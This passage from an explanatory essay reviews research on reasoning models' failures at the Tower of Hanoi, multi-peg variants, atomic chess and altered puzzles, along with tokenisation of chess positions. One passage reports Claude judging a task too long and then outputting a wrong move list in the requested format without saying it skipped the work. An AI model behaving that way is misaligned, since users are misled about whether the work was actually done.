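This explains the drop in thinking better than a general limit on reasoning does. Chan suspects that training is partly responsible. Reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly uses mathematics and programming problems, and a model that worked through an algorithm by hand for hundreds of steps would rarely do well on those. Khan and colleagues compare the drop to people giving up when a task looks hopeless, but they offer no measurements of people to support the comparison.

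Chan's observation also affects how to interpret failures on the tallest towers. If a model writes down moves without working them out, the position of its first error is little evidence of how well it could apply the rules if it did work them out. Shojaee and colleagues found that on towers of eight or more disks, models sometimes got further before their first error with thinking turned off than with it on. That would be odd if the models put equal effort into working out the moves in both modes.

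Claude still failed to do what the prompt asked. It could have stopped after saying the task was too long. Instead, it gave a wrong list in the requested format, and a user who looked only at the list would not have known that Claude had skipped the work.

Giving up cannot explain all the failures, however. Chan saw models give up with nine or more disks, but R1 already failed in more than four out of five attempts with eight. He also gives no count of how often models gave up, and he describes only Claude models.

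It is also unclear how many of the failed lists broke a rule and how many simply ended before the puzzle was solved. The simulator recorded what kind of error ended each attempt, but the published analysis mostly reports where the errors occurred.

### Handing over the algorithm

In another test, Shojaee and colleagues included the recursive algorithm in the prompt as pseudocode and told the models to keep track of the top disk on each peg. The researchers expected the models to do better, because finding a method should take more work than carrying one out. But the models did no better, and their accuracy collapsed at roughly the same tower height as it had without the algorithm.

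Chan thinks the pseudocode didn't help because the models already knew the algorithm. Claude wrote it out unprompted when he asked for nine or more disks. If they did know it, the lack of improvement suggests that they had trouble carrying out the steps.

The recursive algorithm is also awkward to follow by hand. To move eight disks, it first calls itself for seven, then for six, and so on down to one. By the time the solver writes the first move, eight calls are open, and the solver has to remember which pegs each one uses and what remains to be done. An easier method needs almost no memory. Starting with the smallest disk, the solver alternates between moving that disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it.

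In the three-disk solution, disk 1 moves from peg 0 to 2, from 2 to 1, from 1 to 0 and from 0 to 2 again, and the moves in between are forced. Disk 1 follows the same cycle for any odd number of disks and the reverse cycle for any even number. The Apple researchers gave their models the recursive version, so their result does not show how the models would have done with easier instructions.

Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, to answer the objection that the models already knew the algorithm. Red and blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colours, and the solver has to swap the two sides. Checkers can only move forward, by sliding into the empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. Swapping four checkers of each colour takes 24 moves. The models again did about as badly with an algorithm as without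 one.

This reply is weaker than it looks because the Checker Jumping pseudocode describes a search rather than prescribing the 24 moves. The search tries every possible move from a position and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that followed it would have to work through many dead ends, so the task was much longer than writing down 24 known moves. A fairer test would have given the models a rule that determined each next move, as the smallest-disk method does for the Tower of Hanoi.

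### Writing a program instead

Opus and Lawsen avoided the long list of moves in another way, by asking models for a function in Lua, a small programming language, that would print the solution for 15 disks. They report very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, with answers of under 5,000 tokens. They give no exact figures and admit that they ran too few trials for a strong statistical result. The finding is still plausible, since a recursive Hanoi function takes about ten lines and appears in many programming textbooks.

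Such a program shows that a model can state the procedure precisely enough for a computer to run. The computer then makes the 32,767 moves, so a test that allows code doesn't measure whether the model could make them itself without breaking a rule. Shojaee and colleagues give this as their reason for not allowing code. They compare the restriction to making students integrate by hand in an exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the students can work it out.

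Chan objects that a capable person would also write a program. In his view, noticing that a task suits a computer is part of intelligence. Chatbots such as ChatGPT already come with tools for running code, so he sees little reason to judge the language model without them. Khan and colleagues similarly describe an "agentic gap" between what a model can work out and what it can do when it can only write text.

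Their own experiments used River Crossing rather than the Tower of Hanoi. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini solved only the simplest versions and sometimes declared solvable puzzles logically impossible. With Python, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, found that it failed and switched to another. GPT-4o, with the same tool, also began with a bad plan but missed the mistake and gave an invalid solution. These are individual conversations, so they are weak evidence of how often either outcome would occur. They do show that access to code does not by itself keep a model within the rules, because GPT-4o used its program to carry out a bad plan without checking the result.

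If the goal is to get the disks moved, the program counts as a solution, and letting the model write code is the better approach. But the Lua test does not show whether a model can apply a simple rule hundreds of times in its own output.

### How small errors add up

Even a model that rarely errs will often fail on a long enough list. Let p be the per-step accuracy, the probability that the next move is correct when all the earlier ones were. The first move is correct with probability p, the first two with probability p × p, and so on. If p stays the same throughout, a list of L moves is entirely correct with probability

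P(success) = p^L.

The shortest solution with n disks takes L = 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the exponent L and roughly squares the chance of success.

| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

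Accuracy can therefore fall from near-perfect to near-zero over a few extra disks even if the model applies the rules equally well throughout. Khan and colleagues criticize the Apple paper for not comparing its results with this baseline. Opus and Lawsen apply the same formula to tokens instead of moves, which makes the required accuracy look higher. At ten tokens per move, a model needs an accuracy of 0.9999 on each token to reach 0.999 on each move.

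The published positions of the first errors allow a rough comparison of per-move accuracy on short and tall towers. If a model errs at a constant rate and makes its first error at around move 50 on average, it gets about one move in 50 wrong. It would then complete the 31 moves for five disks only 53% of the time, but Claude with thinking solved five disks almost every time. The positions are approximate, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models made each move less reliably on tall towers than on short ones, so errors accumulating at a constant rate are only part of the explanation.

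The results for 10 and 12 disks give another reason to doubt a constant error rate. If the rate were constant, the first error should come at about the same point in any tower tall enough to make an error likely. But Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude got through more than 100 moves without an error with 10 disks, and made its first error before move 50 with 12. They see this as a sign that the model does not apply one method consistently. Chan's finding suggests a simpler explanation, that Claude may have put less work into the taller tower because it had already judged the task too long.

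Shojaee and colleagues also examined whether chance caused the failures. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The main runs used a temperature of 1. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so an unlucky draw cannot cause an error.

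R1 did no better at temperature zero, which removes random sampling. It failed at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with sampling. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that sampling did not cause the collapse and may have delayed it slightly.

The first half of that conclusion is sound but limited. Unlucky draws are only one source of error, and a model at temperature zero will still make a mistake whenever the most probable token is wrong. The formula p^L holds for errors of any origin, so the experiment does not rule out an accumulation of errors. The second half is doubtful. The prompt is the same for every attempt at a given height, and without random draws a model should give nearly the same answer each time. Testing at temperature zero therefore amounts to about one attempt per height, and a model that fails at eight disks 82% of the time anyway would probably fail a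 single attempt there.

### Would people do better by hand?

None of these researchers asked people to write out the moves. Chan says he would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves for ten disks and would write a script instead. He objects that he would then lack general reasoning by the Apple paper's standard.

By this formula, a person who makes about one error in 370 moves has an even chance of writing a perfect list for eight disks. For ten disks, the error rate would have to be about one in 1,480. Many people would probably make errors more often than that, at least on a first attempt and without checking.

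Someone who moves wooden disks can see the position after every move, but someone who writes out a list of moves has to remember the position or write it down. The models also had to write a list, but they could take notes. If recording all three pegs after each move took 40 tokens, the notes would come to about 10,200 tokens for eight disks and about 40,900 for ten. In both cases, the notes and the final list would have fitted within the 64,000-token limit, so the models had room to work as carefully as a patient person with pencil and paper.

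Failing to solve the ten-disk puzzle is weak evidence of a special defect in the models, because many people would fail too. The early errors are stronger evidence, because a careful person who kept notes would probably get past move 50 of the eight-disk solution, where the models typically went wrong. This is a guess, but a small experiment with volunteers could test it.

### Shorter steps

If long answers are the problem, splitting the task across several short answers should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on towers of three to ten disks, with ten trials at each height. They asked the model for a fixed number of moves, then gave it a correct description of the resulting position in a new prompt and asked for the next batch, so Gemini never had to write a long answer.

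Gemini still failed consistently from around eight disks. It used more tokens per request as the towers grew taller, then fewer on the towers it could not solve, much as in the Apple experiment. The length of a single answer is therefore hard to accept as the cause of the failures. Accumulated errors could still explain them, because the model had to get every batch right.

Starting from the middle of a solution adds another difficulty. A solver that writes out the whole solution can continue the pattern, but one that sees only a position has to work out the next move. To do this, the solver finds the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg. All the smaller disks must be on the third peg before that disk can move. The solver then repeats the step for the largest of those smaller disks that is out of place, with the third peg as its target, and so on down.

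After move 4 of the three-disk solution, for example, disk 3 is on peg 2, where it belongs, and disks 2 and 1 are on peg 1. Disk 2 has to go to peg 2, so the next move is disk 1 to peg 0. With eight disks, this chain of reasoning has up to eight steps, and a mistake in any of them can lead the solver to make a legal move in the wrong direction.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then let two copies of the model take turns, each working out the current position from the other's latest moves. The pair did worse, running into trouble from four disks onwards. In most trials they made no illegal moves but moved disks back and forth in long conversations without ever completing the tower. These were failures of planning and should not be counted as rule-breaking.

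Su and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 one move at a time on a simulated tower, where the models used a command to move each disk. After each move, the software reported the new position, so the models no longer had to track it themselves. They also had the full record of earlier moves, and the software blocked any illegal move.

Both models failed on smaller towers than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got caught in loops, returning to earlier positions and often making the same moves from there again. With eight disks, they repeated an earlier continuation about 40% of the time. As the towers grew, the models' choices moved further from both the best moves and random ones. Su and colleagues infer that the models were following fixed habits that happened to work on small towers but not on large ones.

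Su and colleagues suggest that writing the whole solution at once may let a model reproduce a sequence from its training data, while choosing one move at a time removes that help. The extra work of choosing a move from the middle of a solution could also explain the result, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They also ran each setting only once, and they used versions of the models without thinking for the move-by-move play. A reasoning model might have noticed that it was going in circles.

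The models were shown the current position and still moved in loops, so their difficulty is not only remembering where the disks are. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether the models follow the rules, because the software enforced them.

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show at what tower height models from late 2026 would begin to fail, or whether those models would still give up on a long list of moves.

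## What happens when the puzzle gains pegs or the chess rules change?

A correct Tower of Hanoi solution doesn't show whether the model applied the three rules at every move or reproduced a solution that appears many times in its training data, because the list of moves looks the same in both cases. Failures are also hard to interpret. *Improving Reachability on Reasoning Puzzles* notes that a model may fail on a large puzzle because it can't find a method, because it can't carry the method out faithfully, or because there are so many steps.

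Changing the game can help show whether a model applies the rules as written or only repeats what it has learned. A model that only repeats will tend to play the old solution in the new game, while one that applies the rules should adapt. But the test can catch a model breaking rules out of habit only if the old solution is illegal in the new game. When the Tower of Hanoi gains pegs, the old solution still works but wastes moves. In atomic chess, where captures cause explosions, a good move from ordinary chess can be legal and still lose the game.

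### Eight disks in 33 moves

A fourth peg gives the smaller disks two places to wait while the largest one moves, which makes the solution much shorter. In 1941, J. S. Frame and B. M. Stewart each described a procedure for any number of pegs. With p pegs and n disks, it has three stages:

1. Choose a number k smaller than n and move the k smallest disks to a spare peg, using all p pegs.
2. Move the other n − k disks to the target, using the p − 1 pegs that are still available. The peg with the small disks is out of use, because no larger disk may rest on them.
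3. Move the k smallest disks onto the target, again using all p pegs.

Write F(p, n) for the number of moves this takes with the best choice of k. One disk takes one move, so F(p, 1) = 1, and three pegs give the familiar F(3, n) = 2^n − 1. For four or more pegs and at least two disks,

F(p, n) = min [2F(p, k) + F(p − 1, n − k)], where k runs from 1 to n − 1.

The term 2F(p, k) counts the moves in the two transfers of the small disks, and F(p − 1, n − k) counts the moves in the transfer of the large disks between them.

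With four disks on four pegs and k = 1, the smallest disk moves to a spare peg in one move, the other three cross in seven moves using the remaining three pegs, and the smallest disk rejoins them in one more. The total is nine moves, and no other k does better. For eight disks on four pegs, no k does better than 4. The four smallest disks take nine moves, the four largest take 15 on three pegs, and the four smallest take another nine, for a total of 33. A fifth peg reduces these stages to 7, 9 and 7 moves, for a total of 23.

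A fourth peg saves more moves as the tower gets taller. *The Tower of Hanoi* (Qi, 2025) lists the four-peg minimum as 49 moves for ten disks and 129 for fifteen. On three pegs, the same towers need 1,023 and 32,767 moves.

### Is the procedure optimal?

A procedure that solves the puzzle in a certain number of moves does not prove that a shorter solution is impossible. The short proof for three pegs does not carry over to four, because the smaller disks can occupy two pegs in many ways when the largest disk moves, and a proof has to show that none of these arrangements saves moves.

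Bousch (2014), in *La quatrième tour de Hanoï*, proved that on four pegs no solution beats the Frame–Stewart procedure. The minimum for n disks is

2^∇0 + 2^∇1 + … + 2^∇(n−1),

where ∇i stands for the largest integer m with m(m + 1)/2 ≤ i. For eight disks, the sum is 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 33. The formula also shows why tall towers are so much easier on four pegs. Each extra disk adds a power of two, but the power rises only after one disk, then after two more, then after three more, and so on. On three pegs it rises with every disk.

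The procedure is still only conjectured to be optimal for five or more pegs. Grosu's *A new lower bound for the Towers of Hanoi problem* (2015) described the general problem as open after Bousch's proof, and Mehiri's *The Parity-Constrained Four-Peg Tower of Hanoi Problem and Its State Graph* (2026) still does. *Self Similarities of the Tower of Hanoi Graphs* (2016) mentions a proof of the Frame–Stewart conjecture in its full title, but it claims the result only for four pegs.

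The Frame–Stewart method solves eight disks on five pegs in 23 moves, but the general theory does not prove that this is the minimum. An experimenter who needed certainty could check by computer search, since this puzzle has only 5^8 = 390,625 possible positions.

With nine pegs, eight disks can be moved without any search. Each of the seven smaller disks goes to its own peg, the largest moves to the target, and the other seven follow from largest to smallest. This takes 7 + 1 + 7 = 15 moves, and adding more pegs cannot reduce that number. When the largest disk makes its last move, onto the empty target, every smaller disk must be on one of the other pegs. Each smaller disk has therefore moved at least once and must move at least once more, so n disks need at least 2n − 1 moves.

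### Four disks on five pegs

The same method solves a smaller puzzle in seven moves. The table uses the same numbering as before, and the target is peg 4.

| Move | Disk | From → to | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 | Peg 3 | Peg 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 4, 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| 1 | 1 | 0 → 1 | 4, 3, 2 | 1 | empty | empty | empty |
| 2 | 2 | 0 → 2 | 4, 3 | 1 | 2 | empty | empty |
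| 3 | 3 | 0 → 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | empty |
| 4 | 4 | 0 → 4 | empty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 → 4 | empty | 1 | 2 | empty | 4, 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 → 4 | empty | 1 | empty | empty | 4, 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 → 4 | empty | empty | empty | empty | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

The minimum is 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 moves, compared with 15 for four disks on three pegs. The solver here doesn't need recursion or a choice of k, and no disk lands on another until the fifth move.

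### What a failure would show

The length of the solutions could partly explain the collapse on three-peg towers. Adding pegs removes most of that length while keeping the number of disks the same. The table compares solutions for eight disks, counting ten tokens per move. The last two columns give the chance of getting every move right at per-move accuracies of 98% and 99%. The 98% figure matches the early errors in the Apple experiment.

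| Pegs | Moves | Tokens | 98% per move | 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 255 | 2,550 | 0.6% | 8% |
| 4 | 33 | 330 | 51% | 72% |
| 5 | 23 | 230 | 63% | 79% |
| 9 | 15 | 150 | 74% | 86% |

A model writing out the 15-move solution for nine pegs would usually finish without an illegal move, even at the higher error rate. If it nearly always made an illegal move, neither the token limit nor accumulated small errors could explain that.

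A comparison at nearly equal length would be even better. Five disks on three pegs, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve with thinking on, take 31 moves, and eight disks on four pegs take 33. If a model solved the familiar three-peg puzzle but regularly failed on the four-peg one, the cause would have to be something other than length. The model might not know the Frame–Stewart procedure, or it might choose a bad k and get stuck. Putting the full procedure in the prompt would help distinguish these problems from trouble with the rules themselves.

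Extra pegs make planning harder because there are more legal moves to choose from, up to ten at a time with five pegs, compared with at most three in the three-peg puzzle. But checking whether a move is legal is as easy as before, because the solver only has to compare the sizes of the top disks on two pegs.

### Illegal moves and wasted moves

A three-peg solution stays legal when the puzzle gains pegs, since no rule requires a solver to use all of them. A model that has memorized the 255-move solution for eight disks can therefore use it to solve a five-peg puzzle, taking 232 more moves than necessary. If the prompt asked for the shortest solution, the model has failed to follow that instruction but has still obeyed the rules of the puzzle.

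A fair test would therefore record illegal moves separately from wasted ones, note which of the three rules each illegal move broke, and note whether the tower reached its target. If the test only measured how often a model found the shortest solution, a model that ignored two pegs would score the same as one that put a large disk on a small one.

Existing tests don't always distinguish illegal moves from wasted ones in the same way. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) accepts any valid sequence of moves, however long, which is the right choice for measuring legality. But it also counts as invalid picking up a disk and putting it back on the same peg. That move changes nothing and puts no larger disk on a smaller one, so it would fit better under wasted moves.

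If a model given eight disks and five pegs attempts the 255-move three-peg solution out of habit and makes an error at move 50, length is again a possible cause, even though a 23-move solution was available. Scorers have to check which solution the model was attempting. This hardly matters with four disks on five pegs, because even the three-peg solution has only 15 moves. The smaller puzzle is therefore the cleaner test, although it looks too easy to be interesting.

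### A test that nobody seems to have published

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of reasoning models on a Tower of Hanoi with four or more pegs. There also seem to be no well-documented anecdotes, meaning ones that name the model and its reasoning effort, quote the prompt, give the number of pegs and disks, and show the illegal move. The claim that reasoning models start to break the rules when the puzzle gains pegs therefore appears to be supported, at most, by poorly documented anecdotes.

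Researchers have kept the Tower of Hanoi at three pegs even when they varied much else. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine families of puzzles with adjustable difficulty, but for the Tower of Hanoi it adjusts only the number of disks. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) comes closest to varying the number of pegs. Its prompt template has a slot for that number, and its runs begin and end with disks in random arrangements, but every listed configuration uses three pegs.

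An example in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows why errors in the familiar version are hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model run with thinking turned off, had to move seven disks on three pegs. It listed 22 correct moves, then illegally put disk 5 on a peg that held disk 3. It continued with invalid moves up to move 63, where it wrote that all the disks had arrived. Seven disks need 127 moves, while six need 63. The model may have been partly reproducing the pattern of a shorter tower, or it may have lost track of the disks and stopped at 63 by coincidence. With five pegs, any reliance on the three-peg pattern would have been visible in its moves.

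The missing experiment would take little work. A three-peg simulator needs only its number of pegs changed, and an answer for four disks on five pegs fits in fewer than 100 tokens. Until someone runs the experiment, the three-peg results are a poor basis for predicting whether models would succeed or fail, because the models of 2025 had trouble with long lists of moves and this answer has only seven.

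### A variant that makes the old solution illegal

If a model repeats the three-peg solution on a puzzle with extra pegs, the only sign is wasted moves. A stricter version of the puzzle would expose the repetition. Mehiri's paper, which is pure mathematics and doesn't involve language models, describes one with four pegs. Two pegs accept any disk, one accepts only even-numbered disks, and one accepts only odd-numbered disks. The usual three rules also apply.

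Three disks can move from one unrestricted peg (A) to the other (B) in five moves, the fewest possible for three disks on any number of pegs. Disk 1 moves to the odd peg (O), disk 2 to the even peg (E) and disk 3 to B. Then disk 2 moves to B, followed by disk 1.

A solver that copied the seven-move solution for three pegs, using either E or O as the spare peg, would start by moving disk 1 to B, disk 2 to the spare peg and disk 1 on top of disk 2. If the spare peg is O, the second move is illegal because disk 2 is even. If it is E, the third move is illegal because disk 1 is odd. Either way, the learned solution breaks a stated rule within three moves, and a program can detect the violation immediately.

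The solution also stays short as disks are added. Mehiri's recurrences give 15 moves for his procedure with five disks. He only conjectures that his procedures are optimal, but an experimenter could check whether a model's moves are legal without knowing the minimum. No published study seems to have given this variant to a language model.

### Captures that explode

For chess, researchers have changed the rules. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti gave models the same positions under two sets of rules, whereas Pleiss and colleagues had kept the rules and made the positions stranger. Co and Konuganti presented the work in several abstracts for workshops at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The abstracts cover the same two models and give the same range of results, so they amount to one study.

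Atomic chess uses the ordinary board, pieces and notation. In the usual version, a capture removes the captured piece, the capturing piece and any pieces on the eight surrounding squares except pawns. A player can win by removing the enemy king this way. If a white queen takes an undefended knight in ordinary chess, White wins a knight, but in atomic chess White also loses the queen and any white rook or bishop next to the knight.

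The legal moves change too. A player may not make a capture that would blow up their own king, even if it would be legal in ordinary chess. But a pinned piece may make a capture that blows up the enemy king, since that ends the game at once.

In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti use 200 positions from the chess site Lichess, half from ordinary games and half from atomic games. In each, the best move under ordinary rules is a severe blunder under atomic rules. A model that plays ordinary chess out of habit will therefore do well on these positions under ordinary rules and badly under atomic rules. Co and Konuganti call the degree of conflict between the two sets of rules "variant divergence" and treat it as an adjustable level of difficulty.

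*Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on identical positions under ordinary and atomic rules. The researchers measured how many percentage points each move took off the player's chance of winning. The average loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules. There was a gap even when the system prompt, which carries the operator's standing instructions, stated the atomic rule word for word.

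More reasoning reduced the losses in atomic chess but didn't close the gap. Performance collapsed when Co and Konuganti removed the statement of the rule, as expected on positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a blunder under that rule. The models were therefore making some use of the rule when they had it, but they applied it less skillfully than they played ordinary chess.

### How much the ratio says

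How much a ratio of 4.6 matters depends on the loss it multiplies. If a model loses an average of 3 percentage points per move under ordinary rules, it would lose about 6 to 14 points under atomic rules at ratios of 2.1 to 4.6. If it loses 15 points under ordinary rules, it would lose about 32 to 69. The abstracts report the ratios without the underlying losses, so a reader can't tell whether the models played atomic chess slightly worse or much worse.

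The choice of positions also affects the ratio. Each of the 200 positions contains a trap for players who think in terms of ordinary chess. Co and Konuganti found that the comparison hides the effect when the set is unfiltered. The filter makes sense for their benchmark, which they describe as a test of the worst case. Because of the filter, however, the result does not show how often a stated rule and an old habit conflict in practice, or how badly the models play atomic chess in general.

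Part of the gap may also come from the positions rather than from habit, because any mistake, even a random one, may do more damage when one capture can end the game. Scoring random legal moves on the same positions under both sets of rules would show how much of the ratio this explains. It would also help to test good chess players who had just learned the atomic rules. They would surely blunder more than in ordinary chess at first, but that would not show that they had misunderstood the rules.

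The study measures bad moves rather than illegal ones, which is its most important limit as evidence about rule-following. Taking the knight and losing the queen is a terrible move in atomic chess, but it is legal. The abstracts give no rate of illegal moves, although atomic chess would be a good game for measuring one. Experimenters could select positions in which the best move under ordinary rules is a capture that blows up the player's own king. A model that played it would have broken a rule it had just been given.

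### Refuting a move and then playing it

In some of the traces (the reasoning the models wrote before moving), a model correctly worked out what a capture would do under atomic rules, concluded that the move was bad, and then played it. Co and Konuganti call this "unpropagated refutation" because the refutation doesn't affect the final choice. In the example with the queen, the model would write that White loses the queen in the explosion, and then answer with that capture.

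The model applies the rule to the right move and draws the right conclusion before it fails, so the failure is hard to explain as ignorance of the rule. GPT-5's illegal moves on random boards are different, since many of them could come from not recognizing that the king was in check.

Co and Konuganti interpret the pattern as "policy-level memorization", meaning that the model has memorised a way of choosing moves rather than particular games. In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, they write more cautiously that models can partly use an explicit rule but often fail to integrate it into the choice of a move. The cautious version fits the evidence better. A player who has considered several moves may also mix them up at the end, or may decide that all the alternatives are worse. A reader of the trace would have to rule out both before attributing the choice to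 a memorised habit.

It's unclear how common the pattern is. The abstracts describe it as recurring and as the dominant failure of its type, but they don't give the number of positions in which it appeared. It would also be useful to know how reasoning effort affects the pattern, since longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to refute a move and to lose track of the refutation.

The abstracts also describe the refuted moves in two different ways. In most of them, the model recognises that a move is bad under atomic rules. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, the model reasons that an action "violates the stated rule" and then submits it anyway. A move can lose the game under a rule without violating that rule. The difference matters when applying the finding to rules that forbid something, because a model might follow a prohibition more reliably than tactical advice it worked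 out for itself.

Both models date from early 2026, and newer models from both companies have since replaced them. No later test of atomic chess seems to exist.

### Rabbits that cannot breed

Results are similar for altered puzzles without a board. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), Jang, Kim and colleagues changed well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer applied. One is based on a puzzle in which a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows each month according to the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A non-reasoning model gave this answer. A reasoning model dismissed it as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

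In another case, the prompt stated that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but the model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. Jang and colleagues call this tendency reasoning rigidity. They stress that the model often understands the condition before overriding it, much as the models in the atomic chess study played moves they had already refuted.

Their collection has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles, which are built on ten basic ideas. For the mathematics problems, a language model proposed five altered versions of each of 220 competition and benchmark questions. Another model and then a person checked that each version was consistent and solvable and had a different answer from the original. Only 84 of the 1,100 versions passed. A model that repeats the known solution to the original question is therefore always wrong on these problems.

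To separate misunderstanding from overriding, Jang and colleagues had a language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each solution and judge whether the solution recognised the altered conditions. The researchers then calculated how often the solutions that recognised them had the right final answer. The table compares Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base. The questions come from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and MATH500, a standard benchmark.

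| | Qwen2.5, AIME | QwQ, AIME | Qwen2.5, MATH500 | QwQ, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the conditions | 75.6% | 81.8% | 70.4% | 71.4% |
| Correct, if recognised | 59.1% | 49.2% | 56.0% | 47.6% |
| Correct overall | 45.8% | 42.5% | 40.9% | 34.8% |

The reasoning model recognised the conditions at least as often as the other model but was less likely to reach the right answer afterwards. The differences in accuracy are eight to ten percentage points. Jang and colleagues report margins of error of about six to eight points on each figure, so the margins overlap. The reasoning model was less accurate on both sets of questions, but this is only one pair of models, from before mid-2025.

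Jang and colleagues also estimated how much of each solution followed the old pattern. They converted each paragraph into a numerical representation of its meaning and checked whether it was closer to the original solution or to the correct solution of the altered problem. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs resembled the original, then fell sharply. The reasoning models' solutions tended to resemble the original more as they went on. The measure is rough, because an altered problem shares much of its vocabulary with the original, and a paragraph can resemble the old solution without wrongly following it.

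The growing resemblance does not necessarily conflict with the atomic chess result, where more reasoning helped, because the two studies compare different things. Co and Konuganti changed the reasoning effort of the same model, whereas Jang and colleagues looked at how solutions develop from beginning to end. A model that has gone wrong early may write more because it keeps running into contradictions, in which case the error causes the length. Testing whether extra reasoning strengthens old habits would require running the altered problems on one model at several levels of effort.

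Assuming a typo can also be reasonable. People make mistakes when they ask for help, and a person given a description of the Tower of Hanoi with a note that it was something else might suspect one too. A sensible reader would point out the oddity and solve the problem as written, or ask whether it was a mistake. A typo is much less plausible when the problem includes a condition such as "permanently infertile" or a formal rule about which disks a peg accepts.

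## Does tokenisation explain the failures?

Tokenisation probably explains some of the illegal chess moves that models make when they write little before answering, but almost none of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text of a chess position into tokens and gives the model a number for each one, so the model doesn't receive the position letter by letter. It could therefore know all the rules of chess and still be wrong about where the pieces are.

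### How a tokeniser builds its chunks

Most language models use a tokeniser based on byte-pair encoding. A program builds the tokeniser from a large sample of text, starting with each character as its own token. It repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often and merges it into a new token. If the sample contains many chess positions, P and P may merge into PP, and later PP and P into PPP. The merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which is about 150,000 tokens for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The finished tokeniser applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text.

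Before merging, the tokeniser cuts the text into pieces, and no merge can cross a cut. Qwen2.5's tokeniser makes every digit a separate piece and keeps unbroken runs of letters together. Applied by hand to the board field of the example with the pinned knight, these rules give 23 tokens:

`4 | r | 1 | k | 1 | / | 8 | / | 8 | / | 8 | / | 8 | / | 8 | / | 4 | N | 3 | / | 4 | K | 3`

Every token is a single character, because each letter has a digit on both sides and so can't merge with another letter. But no token encodes the rook's position on e8. The model has to count the four empty squares before the rook to place it on the fifth file, and do the same for the knight and the king to determine that all three are on the e-file. If the rook were on d8, `r` would still be the second token, and only the digits around it would change.

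On crowded boards, letters merge as well. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) shows that Qwen2.5's tokeniser produces tokens such as RK and PPP from neighbouring pieces. When White has castled and only the rook on f1 and the king on g1 remain on the first rank, that rank is written `5RK1` in FEN, which the tokeniser splits into 5, RK and 1. The model receives RK as a single number, and must have learned from other text that this number stands for an R followed by a K.

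The tokeniser merges the letters, but the digits are part of FEN and would cause the same trouble with any tokeniser. Some other ways of writing the rank remove one of these problems, and others remove both.

| Format | Rook on f1, king on g1 | Letters can merge | Digits replace empty squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEN | `5RK1` | yes | yes |
| FEN with spaces | `5 R K 1` | no | yes |
| Drawn board with spaces | `. . . . . R K .` | no | no |

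### What should happen if the models misread the board

The strongest form of the hypothesis is that models would follow the rules if they could read the position correctly. In the pinned knight example, a model that miscounts by one square and places the rook on d8 will treat Nc3 as legal. Nc3 would be legal with the rook there, so the model could make an illegal move while applying the rules correctly.

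If tokenisation is the main cause of illegal moves, models should make fewer of them when every square has its own token. The rate of illegal moves should also change with the notation, even if the position stays the same. Illegal moves should disappear in games where the tokens directly show the pieces and their locations.

### Writing out every square

Some evidence supports the first prediction. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a position and a move and asked for the resulting position. Qwen3-8B scored 47.4% with drawn boards and 3.9% with FEN. The gap was smaller for larger models but still substantial.

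The score is the share of the board's eight ranks that the answer gets right. Since a move changes at most two ranks, a model that copied the old position would score at least 75%. Misread squares alone are therefore unlikely to explain a score of 3.9%. Many answers were probably unusable, and Kim and colleagues found that models followed the required format less often with FEN.

After training on the task, Qwen3-8B gave practically every answer in the right format. The table shows how often the whole position was correct. The shorter responses averaged about 270 tokens and the longer ones about 650.

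| Format | Shorter responses | Longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| FEN throughout | 53.9% | 61.3% |
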